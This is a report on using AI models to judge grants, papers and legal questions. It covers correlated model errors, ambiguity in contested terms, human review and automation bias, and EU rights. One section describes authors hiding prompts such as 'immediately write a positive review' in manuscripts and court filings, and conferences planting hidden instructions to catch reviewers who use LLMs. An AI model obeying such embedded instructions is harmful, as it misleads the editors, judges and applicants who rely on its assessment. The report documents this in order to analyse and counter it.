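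To apply this correlation to the example of three reviewers, suppose, as a simplification, that they act as copies of one another in 39% of cases and independently in the rest. The majority is then wrong in about 14% of cases (0.39 × 20% + 0.61 × 10.4%), compared with 20% for a single reviewer and 10.4% for an independent panel. The panel still helps, but it removes only about 60% of the errors that an independent panel would.

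Kohli's panel of models was right 72.0% of the time, about the same as its best member (71.8%). A panel of equally good judges whose errors were independent would have reached about 94%. On two similar datasets, the best single model was more accurate than the panel (84.2% against 77.7%, and 91.2% against 88.7%). Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

Panels can still be worthwhile. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labelling products for online shops, combined 21 judges, some of which were the same model with a different prompt. The 21 judges were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes, yet the panel beat every individual judge. Errors were more similar within a model family (a correlation of 0.53) than between families (0.34), so adding a different company's model helped more than adding another prompt. An institution rarely knows in advance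 which model is best for its cases, and a panel reduces the harm from choosing a bad one.

Disagreement within a panel is a useful warning of error. When all nine of Kohli's models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, and when at least one disagreed, the majority was wrong 37% of the time. But 9% is far more than the 0.02% expected of nine independent judges, so a unanimous verdict is much weaker evidence than it looks. The 9% and 37% error rates are probably higher than in routine work, because Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree.

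Shared errors also matter when separate institutions use similar models. Kim and colleagues simulated employers who each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If 20 employers ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3% would get no interview anywhere (0.75²⁰). If all 20 used the same model, 75% would get none. When each employer used a randomly chosen model, about 20% still got none. Some of these applicants were presumably unsuited to the job, and competent human recruiters would also agree on many rejections. But if a model undervalues a researcher's work, every funder that uses a similar model could undervalue it too.

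The overlap also weakens checks on AI-written work. In the same study, model judges marked wrong answers as correct when they would have made the same mistake, and so overrated models less accurate than themselves. A model similar to the one that wrote a proof or an analysis is therefore a poor choice to review it.

### Hidden instructions to AI reviewers

Some authors have put hidden instructions in their manuscripts that tell an AI reviewer to praise the paper. A model that follows such an instruction once may repeat the error wherever reviewers use it.

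Few papers are known to contain hidden instructions to AI reviewers. Reporters at Nikkei Asia found 17 on arXiv, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Some Researchers Are Hiding Secret Messages in Their Papers*. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) counted 18 in July 2025, when arXiv was receiving more than 20,000 papers a month. These counts are a minimum, because authors can remove the instructions before making a paper public. The blog post *Hey, Neurips and ICML. Time to do some scraping of your submissions* urges the two conferences to search every paper they receive, which would give a much better estimate.

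The practice has since reached journals. Times Higher Education's *AI prompt paper retracted by publisher after investigation* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the publisher Taylor & Francis retracted a paper containing phrases such as "immediately write a positive review". Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) describes a similar instruction in a preprint, which was missing from the version a journal published.

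Mike Masnick of Techdirt reported in August 2026 that a plaintiff without a lawyer hid instructions for AI models in court filings and hid more after being caught. A Louisiana judge, Scott Schlegel, had warned a year earlier that such text could bias a summary or influence a triage system without the judge seeing it. When lawyers tested several models, some flagged the hidden text, but others did not.

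ICML declared in 2025 that hiding an instruction to obtain a favourable review is scientific misconduct, even though it had forbidden its reviewers to use LLMs. It compared this to offering a bribe to a reviewer who is not allowed to take one (quoted in Willison, 2025).

The statement allows organisers to use hidden instructions to detect AI-written reviews, and ICML did so in 2026. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) report in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* that the conference caught 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use LLMs but had used them in 795 reviews, about 1% of all reviews. It rejected 497 papers submitted by 398 of these reviewers. A person checked every flagged review, and the organisers estimated the chance of even one false accusation at 1 in 10,000.

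The method works only because models follow instructions they find in a document. In ICML's tests, most models did so more than 80% of the time. The organisers asked only for harmless phrases, and getting a model to change its verdict may be harder. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* reports that some AI reviewers remain highly vulnerable to manipulation, while others resist it much better.

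NeurIPS copied the approach later in 2026, and the hidden text misled at least one reviewer. Sören Auer, a computer scientist reviewing for the conference, told The Transmitter (*Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews*, 2026) that he had at first rejected a paper because he thought its authors had written the text. He changed his mind after finding similar text in a second paper. The organisers have told reviewers who notice the text not to penalise authors for it, but a reviewer who doesn't ask about it may still do so.

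### How people compare

Human judges are often less consistent than models. In the car accident experiment, federal judges split about evenly between the legally expected answer and the other one, while GPT-5 gave the same answer every time. Expert reviewers of the same UK grant proposal also agreed only weakly, so an applicant's result depended heavily on who read it.

But people's errors seem to overlap less. Kohli estimates that ten people are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes on the tasks where nine models were worth 2.2 to 2.5. The estimate for people is somewhat high because it simulates ten strangers who label each item separately, while members of a real panel often have similar training, read the same reviews and discuss the cases.

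Suppose that a person errs in 30% of cases and a model in 20%, and that people err independently of one another and of the model.

| Who decides, by majority | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|
| One person | 30% |
| Three people | 22% |
| One model, or three copies of it | 20% |
| Two people and one model | 17% |
| Five people | 16% |

The model is more accurate than a single person or a panel of three people, but less accurate than a panel of five. A panel of two people and the model is more accurate than either three people or the model alone. This supports the UK grant study's suggestion that a model could replace one of several reviewers. However, the two people must reach their own views before they see the model's verdict. If they adopt its verdict instead, the panel is wrong 20% of the time, the same as the model alone.

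## What is lost when a model settles a contested term?

Rubrics often contain words such as "harmful" or "reasonable", which people can legitimately read in several ways. Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue that ambiguity collapse, in which a model picks one reading, can do damage even if that reading is defensible, because it skips the debate that would normally settle the meaning. Their objection is strongest when an institution is supposed to settle the meaning itself and hasn't done so.

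### Ambiguity and vagueness

A term is ambiguous if it has several distinct meanings. "Harmful", for example, can refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm. A term is vague if it has one meaning with an unclear boundary. "Tall" is vague because there is no exact height at which a person becomes tall.

Many terms are both ambiguous and vague. If a platform decides that "harmful" means emotionally harmful, it still has to decide how upsetting a post must be before it will remove it. A definition in the prompt can remove the ambiguity and still leave the model to decide borderline cases. When DOGE asked ChatGPT about "DEI" without defining it, the model had to choose both the meaning and the boundary.

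### Three levels of harm

Gur-Arieh and colleagues sort the risks by whether they affect the process of deciding, the output, or the vocabulary that people share.

One risk is that people deliberate less. Researchers who sort interview answers by hand argue about the ones that fit no category, and sometimes change the categories as a result. If a model labels every answer, the researchers may never notice the ones that don't fit. Another risk is that authority moves to the model's designers. The company that trained a model influences how it interprets a statute, but nobody gave the company that job, and a losing party can't appeal against its training choices as they could against a judge's interpretation.

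A value choice can look like a neutral finding in a model's output. Suppose a manager asks a model which applicant is the most qualified. "Most qualified" could mean the most productive or the best leader, and the output may name one applicant with no indication that the model had to choose between these meanings.

If one reading of a contested term becomes the default, the shared vocabulary is poorer for it. When researchers have a model label posts as "toxic" and others reuse the labels, the model's reading of the word spreads with the data. Precedent can also lock in a court's reading, but judges can limit this by deciding cases narrowly or declining to decide them. Using models from several companies may not do much to prevent a single default, since the models make many of the same errors and could apply the same reading too.

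The paper illustrates these risks with examples but does not measure how often they occur.

### The Iowa library books

The Iowa law, passed in May 2023, bars school libraries from stocking any book that describes or visually depicts a "sex act". *An Iowa District Used AI to Figure Out Which Books to Ban* (Pendharkar, 2023) reports that an assistant superintendent in the Mason City school district asked ChatGPT about roughly 50 titles that schools across the country had commonly banned. Gur-Arieh and colleagues incorrectly write that the district had ChatGPT screen its entire catalogue.

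For each title, an Iowa school district asked ChatGPT, "Does [book] contain a description or depiction of a sex act?" Any title that got a "yes" had to come off the shelves (Hagy, 2023, *The Iowa school superintendent who used ChatGPT to ban books*). The district removed 19 books.

According to The Gazette, the law refers to a section of the Iowa Code that defines "sex act", which makes the term less open to interpretation than it looks. The district's question left that definition out. Even with the definition, "description" is vague. For example, a novel may say that two characters spent the night together and leave the reader to infer that they had sex. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call the Bible a borderline case because some passages allude to sex acts. A "yes" or "no" answer doesn't show that a book is borderline, so the district could not tell which books someone most needed to read.

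Some of the answers may also have been wrong however the term was defined. The question gave only a book's title, so ChatGPT had to rely on what it had learned about the book in training. One of the 19 books was *Friday Night Lights*, Buzz Bissinger's book about high school football. The district put it back after The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported the ban.

ChatGPT may not have displaced much deliberation. District Administration's *How this Iowa district deployed AI to ban 19 books* reports that the state had given schools no clear guidance and that no parent had challenged a book in the district for at least 20 years. The assistant superintendent, Bridgette Exman, said that staff could not feasibly read every book and had "more important things to do". Administrators also checked the list with a librarian, according to The Verge Today. Without ChatGPT, they might have removed every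 title on the list. Because the district disclosed its question and its rule, outsiders could challenge the result, as Bissinger did.

### Judges who ask about ordinary meaning

American judges often interpret a legal text by asking what its words mean to ordinary speakers of English. Newsom (2024) explained why he had asked chatbots whether "landscaping" in an insurance policy covered installing an in-ground trampoline. He had spent hours on the question, and dictionaries had not settled it.

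Newsom's main reason is that models learn from vast amounts of everyday writing, so they should be able to predict how people use a word. They can also take context into account, and they cost far less than a survey of the public. He thinks they could make interpretation more transparent too. He published his questions and the full answers, while judges seldom explain why they preferred one dictionary's definition to another's. He proposes using models only to supplement dictionaries and other traditional tools. The chatbots' answers did not decide this case, because the contractor had stated in his insurance application that he did not install playground equipment.

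ChatGPT answered that installing the trampoline could count as landscaping. Gur-Arieh and colleagues object that asking the question assumes there is one correct answer, and that ChatGPT's reply left out the rival readings on which the dispute depended. But Newsom also asked Google's Bard, and his appendix shows that Bard gave a broad definition that included the trampoline and a narrow one that did not, and added that there was no right or wrong answer. So ambiguity collapse is not inevitable, even with the chatbots of early 2024.

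Newsom later regretted asking whether the trampoline was landscaping. He decided that models, like dictionaries, are better used to find out what a word generally means than to apply it to the facts of a case.

The main empirical objection is that a model's answer can depend on how the judge words the question. Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, gave 15 models 138 imaginary insurance disputes and asked about each in nine ways. Of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute, only nine produced the same verdict for every wording. A lawyer could therefore try different wordings and show the court only the one that helped.

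This result exaggerates the problem for a judge who asks a simple question. Some of the wordings would also confuse people, such as asking whether one disagrees that John is not covered. Most of the models were small, and some had not been trained to follow instructions. GPT-4, the strongest, gave the same verdict for at least seven of the nine wordings in 125 of the 138 disputes.

GPT-4's answers to the simplest wording predicted the majority view of ordinary people 83% of the time, after the researchers adjusted the cut-off to fit people's answers. Always answering "covered" would have been right 61% of the time. Purushothama and colleagues consider an error in one case in six too many for a legal tool. Newer models may do better, but the study did not test them.

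Newsom (2024) responded to a related worry in a second opinion that September. A robber had pointed a gun at a cashier without touching them, and would get a longer sentence if the cashier had been "physically restrained". Newsom noticed that Claude gave slightly different answers when he repeated the question. He then asked three models ten times each, and all 30 answers described restraint by bodily contact or a physical object. He argues that ordinary people would also phrase their answers differently, and that what those answers have in common is the term's ordinary meaning.

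That answers the worry about random variation well, but not the worry about changes in wording, since he asked the same question every time. For those changes, he recommends trying several prompts and models and reporting all the results. He adds that judges can already search among dictionaries for a definition they like. The models' common core did not decide this case. It favoured the robber, but precedent bound the court to find that there had been physical restraint, according to the law firm Taylor English.

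Critics also doubt that anyone can test whether a model's interpretation is correct. Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein (2026), in *Generative Misinterpretation*, conclude that models are not yet fit for use in judges' chambers, partly because legal meaning has no accessible ground truth. *Generative Gap Filling* responds with an experiment in which models and people read a real contract with one negotiated term hidden and tried to predict that term. Models were right 88% of the time, experienced lawyers 59%, and members of the public about half the time. The models' accuracy fell to about 60% when the parties had chosen an unusual term.

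The experiment shows that models can recover an agreement people actually made. But legislators sometimes choose a loose word when they cannot agree on a precise one, so a contested word in a statute may have no agreed meaning to recover.

### What is "reasonable"?

In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) asked 26 models and about 250 people for the legally reasonable amount of 25 things. The law leaves the term "reasonable" open on purpose. The models' answers mostly fell within the range of people's answers but varied much less. The table shows some of the things for which the models' median differed from people's.

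| Reasonable amount | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Days the government can detain an immigrant before removal | 10 | 90 |
| Weeks a person waits for a criminal trial | 6 | 12 |
| Months an employer can stop a former employee from working for competitors | 6 | 12 |
| Share of profits a carmaker spends on extra safety features | 15% | 5% |

Patel and colleagues conclude that the models' answers lean towards the government and perhaps towards companies. But the answers in the first row may instead reproduce a legal rule, since US immigration law generally gives the government 90 days to remove someone after a final order. Similarly, most of the models answered that a landlord should give 24 hours' notice before entering a flat, which is the legal minimum in several states.

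If so, the models took "legally reasonable" to mean "what the law allows", while many people took it to mean "what seems fair". Both readings are legitimate, but a judge who wanted to know what ordinary people consider reasonable would have received the answer to a different question. The judge could not have discovered this from the number 90 alone, and the researchers had told the models not to explain their answers.

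### When the objection holds

Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge that institutions also have to settle meanings, but argue that a model applies its reading to far more cases, that people are more likely to treat its answer as final, and that institutions have procedures and authors that others can challenge. The last point is true of courts but much less so of grant panels. When a panel rejects a proposal as insufficiently novel, it rarely says what it means by "novel", and its members may each mean something different.

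A funder that writes down its definition, gives it to a model and publishes the prompt may therefore be more open than the panel. It can also have the model judge every application again under a rival definition and list the results that change, which would take a panel weeks. This only works if the model follows the definition, so the funder would have to test that first.

*How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) found that models agreed with people about contested terms about as often as people agreed with one another. On the two most divisive questions, people agreed with one another 51–53% of the time, and models agreed with people 48–54% of the time. On the five least divisive questions, both figures were between 75% and 81%. A model's answer could therefore be a useful extra opinion, but it is a poor substitute for a debate between people who disagree.

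Making models more accurate would not resolve the objection, because it is about who should decide. Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite a study in which several models disagreed in 85% of scenarios about what benefits humanity. They see the disagreement as a sign that the principle has several defensible readings, and say that agreement might be even more troubling because it would hide those readings. The objection therefore applies whether models agree or disagree.

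The objection therefore holds when different readings would change the outcome and the people responsible for choosing between them have not done so. It would have applied to Newsom's case if the court had adopted ChatGPT's answer. It has little force where a rule needs no interpretation, such as a requirement that applications arrive before a deadline. Many rubrics contain both kinds of criteria. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) found that models marking Thai bar exam essays agreed easily on the parts with a fixed answer and disagreed on the parts that required interpretation. An institution could delegate only the criteria that need no interpretation to a model.

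### What the remedies would cost

One remedy Gur-Arieh and colleagues propose is to have the model show rival readings side by side, as Bard did. The extra text is easy to generate, but someone has to read it and choose between the readings. That is reasonable for a judge with one disputed word but impractical for a platform with millions of posts. The choice also depends on which readings the model lists.

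Another option is to send borderline cases to people. In one version, the model judges each case under several paraphrases of the same policy, and a person takes over if the verdicts differ. How many cases people must review depends heavily on how much disagreement the institution tolerates. GPT-4 judged each of the 138 insurance disputes under nine wordings, and the table shows the results of applying three possible rules to its verdicts.

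| A person reviews the dispute if | Share of disputes |
|---|---|
| At least one verdict differs from the majority | 96% |
| At least two differ | 51% |
| At least three differ | 9% |

The first rule would save almost no work. The share would probably be lower with a newer model and without the confusing wordings, but the institution would still need nine verdicts per case. Paraphrasing also cannot reveal a reading that the model gives every time, which is the central problem in ambiguity collapse. A model that always outputs "24 hours" looks certain however the question is worded.

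It would be better to vary the definition. Planting a hedge is landscaping under both of Bard's definitions, so the model could decide that case. The trampoline counts only under the broad definition, so that case would go to a person. This method needs only two verdicts per case, but someone with the authority to define the term has to write the definitions, and if they lead to different verdicts in most cases, most cases will go to people.

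In Mason City, reading the borderline books would have taken a librarian little time. If ten of the 50 or so titles had been borderline and each took eight hours to read, the work would have taken 80 hours.

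## Does human review keep the decision human?

Human review keeps a decision human only if the reviewer has the time, information and freedom to reach a different conclusion from the model's. Few institutions publish enough to show whether their reviewers have all three. In recent experiments, experts corrected many of a machine's errors but not all of them, and some experts gave too little weight to correct advice.

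### What the reviewer does

"Human in the loop" means that a person reviews or signs off on a system's output before it takes effect, but the amount of work involved can vary widely. People checking the output of the UK's Consult tool typically spent about 20 seconds on each answer. That may be enough time to compare a short comment with a list of themes, but not to check a judgment on a lawsuit.

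Courts may not have much time to spare either. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, studied Pakistani trial judges who decided an average of 115 cases a month and spent 16.2 hours a week on legal research and writing, or about 37 minutes per case. For each question, the AI assistant in the study retrieved ten passages from rulings and statutes, about 20 pages in total. Reading them all to check one answer would take a judge most of the 37 minutes.

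What the reviewer reads also matters. DOGE's staff read short descriptions of the humanities grants instead of the applications, so they could not notice what the descriptions left out. The AI Arbitrator provides a draft award for the human arbitrator to read before signing.

Reviewers also need to be able to disagree with a model without putting themselves at a disadvantage. Officials can blame the software if they wrongly agree with it, but they have no such excuse if they wrongly overrule it. Agreeing is also quicker if the form asks for reasons only when they disagree. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues that people can keep formal authority while the system changes what they focus on and feel responsible for.

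### Automation bias and the opposite mistake

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence gives reason to doubt it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 1999 study in which flight crews followed automated recommendations that they would not have made themselves, and cross-checked less when the automation was there. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) suggests that language models add to the problem because their fluent explanations make their advice more credible.

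Automation bias may be weaker among experts doing their own jobs. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of the bias in nine studies and none in four others. Many of the nine tested paid online workers on unfamiliar tasks, such as predicting whether a defendant would reoffend. The other four all tested experts on tasks from their own work.

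Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake and overrule a model that is right. Suppose that the model is wrong in a share e of cases, and that the reviewer overturns a share c of its wrong verdicts and a share w of its correct ones. Then

errors after review = e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × w

The table shows the result for a reviewer who overturns half of the wrong verdicts and 5% of the correct ones.

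| Model's error rate | Error rate after review |
|---|---|
| 20% | 14% |
| 10% | 9.5% |
| 5% | 7.3% |
| 2% | 5.9% |

The same reviewer improves a poor model's results but worsens a good model's, because a good model leaves few mistakes to catch and many correct verdicts to wrongly overturn. Review can still be worthwhile in the lower rows if the mistakes it catches are much more serious than the ones it adds. But as models improve, reviewers have to be more selective about when they intervene, and they get less practice at finding errors.

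### Experts who checked a machine's work

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested whether 1,339 Greek teachers would correct a wrong grade. Each teacher saw a student's exercise with five answers, already marked right or wrong, and a suggested grade of 5 out of 10. The correct grade was 8 for exercises with four right answers and 2 for those with one. The researchers told some teachers that the suggested grade came from a colleague and others that it came from an AI system.

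When the suggested grade was too low, the teachers' own grades were an average of 1.39 points away from the fair grade if the suggestion was labelled as a colleague's, and 1.59 points away if it was labelled as an AI's. In the researchers' regression, the difference was 0.30 points, or 22%. When the suggested grade was too high, the label made no significant difference.

A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would have been 3 points off. Nearly half of that error remained even when it came from a colleague, and the AI label added a smaller amount. No group graded without a suggestion, so some of the remaining error may reflect how strictly teachers mark. The teachers may also have been less careful because no real student received the grades. Still, the AI errors they were more willing to accept were the ones that hurt the student, which is a bad sign for institutions that use people to check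 a model's rejections.

AI help can also distract people from errors they would otherwise find. For *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (2026), Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams. Each team had seven hours to reproduce results from published social science papers and look for coding errors. Some teams worked without AI, and some could use ChatGPT freely. In a third group, ChatGPT led the work, and the people were not allowed to read the paper, code or data themselves.

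The teams without AI reproduced the results 94% of the time, the assisted teams 91% and the AI-led teams 37%. The first two groups did about equally well on most measures, but the teams without AI found significantly more major errors, meaning those that could affect a paper's claims. The experiment used GPT-4 and GPT-4o in 2024, so the 37% is out of date. A better model might find the errors that the assisted teams missed, but the teams might also look less carefully for errors themselves.

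Radiologists made the opposite mistake and gave an AI's predictions too little weight. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that showing them the predictions did not improve their performance on average, while giving them more information about the context did. They also treated the AI's prediction and their own information as independent evidence, which can make someone overconfident when the two agree. The researchers conclude that, unless experts can learn to avoid these mistakes, it is best to give most cases to either a person or the AI alone, and few to a person with AI help. Dividing cases this way would mean giving up the promise that a person decides every one.

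Judges who use risk scores often disagree with them. In one trial, judges followed the recommendations of a tool called the PSA 70% of the time, according to *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions. The review also describes a 2025 study of 62 judges, in which some judges made better decisions than the algorithm by overruling it, and others made worse ones. The better judges seemed to pick out useful information that the algorithm did not use. The worse ones were more likely to jail defendants with an out-of-state address, although the address did little to predict misconduct before trial.

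### When AI help improved the work

The largest experiment with judges was in Pakistan, where Mehmood and colleagues randomly assigned 1,559 judges to three groups. In the first, 1,197 judges received JudgeGPT, an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4 models, and training in how to use it. Another 180 received the assistant and a general course on technology and law, and 182 took only the general course.

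In a district where about a fifth of the judges had the assistant and the specific training, courts resolved 6.3% more cases a year than the researchers would expect without them. The appeal rate did not rise. In blind comparisons of rulings from before and after the training, a GPT model chose the later ruling as the better one about 59% of the time for judges with the assistant and specific training, compared with 42% for the control group. Two Pakistani lawyers agreed with the model's choices about as often as they agreed with each other.

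The 6.3% increase in resolved cases is surprisingly large. If it all came from a fifth of the judges, each of them would have had to resolve about 31% more cases. But by week 40, these judges had sent the assistant a little over 200 prompts each, or about one for every five cases they would normally decide in that time. Some of the increase may therefore have another cause. The researchers randomised judges rather than districts, and they had court records for only one year after the first training.

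The experiment is also better evidence about speed than correctness. Higher courts have not yet ruled on most of the appeals, and the researchers did not test whether judges noticed when the assistant was wrong. In about a fifth of the prompts, judges asked it to do substantive judicial work, such as assessing which decision was right or writing the reasoning with little input from them. The specific training seems to have helped by steering judges towards summaries and text editing, and away from open legal questions whose answers are hard to check.

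Two other studies found improvements. In Livaudais and Iourovitski's *AI-Augmented Peer Review, Collaboration Dynamics, and Human Reviewer Performance*, 133 researchers wrote or rated reviews of 100 manuscripts. Human reviews scored 3.3 out of 5 without AI and between 3.5 and 4.2 with it, depending on the tool. But the scores measured what other researchers thought of the reviews, and both authors work for the company whose tool ranked first. *Improving Medical Assessment Validity with Generative AI* found that teachers classified exam questions more accurately with help from a model that was right 95% of the time, so following its advice would usually have given them the right answer.

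### Green's argument against relying on reviewers

Ben Green, who studies algorithms in government at the University of Michigan, argues that requiring human review can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he surveyed 41 such policies. His first objection is that people cannot provide the required oversight because they are bad at telling when to trust an algorithm. He told the Financial Times that overseers also often have many cases and a tight schedule (Hindi, 2025, in *Green*).

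His second objection is that a promise of human review makes a faulty system look safe, so an agency can adopt a tool that the public would otherwise reject. When the tool fails, the front-line worker who approved its output is blamed, although managers chose the tool and the vendor built it.

Experiments support the claim that human review makes automated decisions look legitimate, a danger Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) call "human-washing". In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, they asked 7,651 people about sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. Participants rated an algorithm's decisions as less fair than a human's, but the difference disappeared when a human reviewed the algorithm's recommendation, even if the review was minimal. Among Black liberals, the difference only shrank. In *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges* (2026), an experiment with 264 people, participants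 also saw joint human and AI decisions as about as fair as human ones.

The evidence for Green's first objection is more mixed. Judges often overrule risk scores, and some are good at it. Experts also seem less prone to automation bias than the online workers in many experiments. A person may also have information that the model lacks, as the radiologists did when they had more context. So the claim that people can't oversee algorithms is too strong. But part of Green's criticism stands, because a policy that only requires a reviewer includes no way to find out whether its reviewers are any good.

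Green proposes "institutional oversight," which would place the burden of proof on agencies. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all, show evidence that the planned human oversight works, and submit both to public review. Running an experiment for every tool would be expensive for a small agency, but agencies that use the same tool for similar cases could share the results. Banks (2026) similarly concludes in *Judges-in-the-loop?* that overseeing high-risk tools in courts is too big a task for judges alone.

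### Designs that test the reviewer

One way to limit automation bias is to have reviewers record their own view before they see the model's output. Earlier laboratory experiments suggest that wrong advice misleads people more when they see it before forming their own judgment. This design takes the most labor, since the reviewer has to do all the work the model was supposed to save. An institution could reserve it for final decisions or a random sample of cases.

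In a random full review, someone who has not seen the model's output judges the complete file. An agency that makes 2,000 decisions a year might pick 100 at random. If the reviewer disagrees with five of the outcomes, the disagreement rate for all 2,000 is probably between 2% and 11%. Competent people sometimes disagree, so the agency would also need to know how often two of its experts disagree when neither has used the model.

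Planted test cases measure the reviewers more directly. The institution adds files with recommendations that it knows to be wrong and counts how many the reviewers correct, much as Goulas and colleagues did with the teachers. It has to include correct recommendations too, because a reviewer who overturned everything would otherwise get a perfect score. If reviewers catch 30 of 50 wrong recommendations, their true catch rate is probably between 45% and 74%, which is precise enough to distinguish effective review from near-automatic approval. The test only works for cases with a clear right answer, so it reveals little about how reviewers handle contested terms.

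Institutions could also publish how often reviewers overrule the model. The La Caixa Foundation's figures imply a rate of 38% (46 of 122 flagged proposals). A rate near zero over thousands of difficult cases would be suspicious. But the rate alone can mislead because it doesn't show whether reviewers overruled the right cases, which planted cases would reveal. In the second row of the table above, the model is wrong in 10% of cases and reviewers overrule it in 9.5%, yet they catch only half of its errors, and almost half of their interventions are mistakes.

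*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* lists further measures, including limits on workload, audits of cases in which the reviewer agreed, and a requirement to give reasons for agreeing as well as for disagreeing. That requirement prevents reviewers from approving without comment, though they could ask a chatbot to write the reasons.

A warning is easier to provide than any of these, but probably less effective. In an experiment with about 200 people, *Warning people about the risk of AI error* found that 93% of participants warned about AI errors later said they had noticed some, compared with 82% of the others. Finding the error in a particular file is harder, though, than noticing that a system makes errors.

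### Why triage is the hard case

All of these designs assume that a person sees the case. In triage, a reviewer who sees only what passed the first sorting cannot correct a wrong rejection. This was the problem with CRANE's grant scheme. Careful experts at the next stage can remove weak proposals that the model let through, but they never see the strong ones it rejected, and the final list may still look excellent to everyone involved.

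In the earlier example of 200 applications, a model rejects half and loses about six of the 20 that experts would rank highest. If the funder has someone read ten of the 100 rejected proposals, chosen at random, the chance that they include at least one of the six is about 48%. On average, the check would recover 0.6 of them. Over several rounds, such samples can show that the model rejects too many good proposals, but they help few of the applicants wrongly rejected in any one round.

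To protect those applicants, someone has to look at every rejection, as La Caixa's reviewers did. Checking them all saves less work, and the reviewers may defer to the model, as the teachers deferred to harsh AI grades. The funder could reduce that risk by mixing rejected proposals with accepted ones and hiding the model's verdict.

Applicants need less protection from rejections they can easily disprove. Technopolis Group's *Governing AI-assisted evaluation in public innovation funding* (2026) separates formal eligibility checks, such as those for deadlines and missing documents, from criteria that require interpretation. An applicant whom software wrongly rejects for missing a deadline can prove the mistake with a receipt, but an applicant rejected for a lack of novelty has no similar proof.

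When a model ranks cases by urgency, every case stays in the queue, but one wrongly ranked at the bottom may wait for months. A simple precaution is to have a person read any case that has waited longer than a fixed time, whatever its score.

### Will reviewers still know how to judge?

Reviewing a model's work requires expertise that people have usually gained by doing the work themselves. A law clerk learns to recognise a weak argument partly by drafting opinions, and a junior grant officer learns what a strong proposal looks like by reading many poor ones. If models take over the drafting and initial screening, the next generation of reviewers may have to review work they have never done.

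Green draws on Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who pointed out in 1983 that automation takes away operators' routine practice but still requires them to step in when something unusual happens. Reviewers have one advantage over industrial plant operators because they usually have time to study a difficult file or ask a colleague.

The experiments described here provide little evidence about this long-run effect. Brodeur's teams worked for a single day, so the errors they missed show what happens while people use AI, not what they forget afterwards. The Pakistani study followed judges' use of the assistant for most of a year but did not test how well they worked without it. To measure a loss of skill, researchers would have to follow trainees who work with AI and trainees who work without it for several years, then have both groups judge the same files unaided.

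There is some evidence that people can also learn a model's mistakes. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* found that people can take on an AI's bias and that a warning reduces the effect. A trainee who learns to judge by reading a model's drafts might therefore come to share its blind spots and be poorly suited to check its work.

An institution could set aside some cases for junior staff to judge without AI, and use the same cases as its random full reviews. If it receives 1,000 cases a year, has ten junior staff and sets aside 10%, each would judge ten cases a year without AI, compared with 100 each if they did all the work. Ten may be too few to learn from, especially if none is unusual. The institution could add old cases whose outcomes it knows, which would give junior staff more practice without delaying anyone's decision.

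## What is a person owed when a model has judged them?

A person judged by a model can claim four things from the institution that used it: notice that a model was used, reasons for the result, a chance to contest it, and a decision by a human being. European law now recognises all four, but mainly for decisions made by software alone and for a short list of sensitive uses. The United States has no general law on any of the four, so people there rely on older rules about how the government must treat individuals. Rejected grant applicants and authors have weak protection in both places.

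### Which decisions European law covers

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. An institution may still automate such a decision if it needs to for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person have a human intervene, give their view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automation must contain its own suitable safeguards.

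In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) made it harder for institutions to avoid the rules on "solely" automated decisions by having a person approve a model's score. SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to pay their debts, argued that it made no decision because the lender that used the score chose whether to lend. The court disagreed. As National Law Review's *CJEU rules GDPR prohibition automated decision making applies credit scoring* explains, calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when entering, carrying out or ending a contract. The German court that referred the case had said that a low score almost always led to a refusal, according to Verfassungsblog (2023).

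Without this ruling, the agency would have had no duty to explain the score to borrowers, even though it could and the lender could not.

One company passed the SCHUFA score to another, but the same reasoning could apply to a grant panel that nearly always follows a model's ranking. It remains unclear how often a decision-maker must follow a model for this reasoning to apply. The judges in the trial described earlier, who followed a risk tool's recommendations 70% of the time, would be a much harder case than a lender who almost never departs from the score.

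The European Commission has proposed changing Article 22. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian employees in Brussels, objects that the proposal abandons the general ban on fully automated decisions. A compromise draft in the Council, where EU governments negotiate, appeared to drop the change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026).

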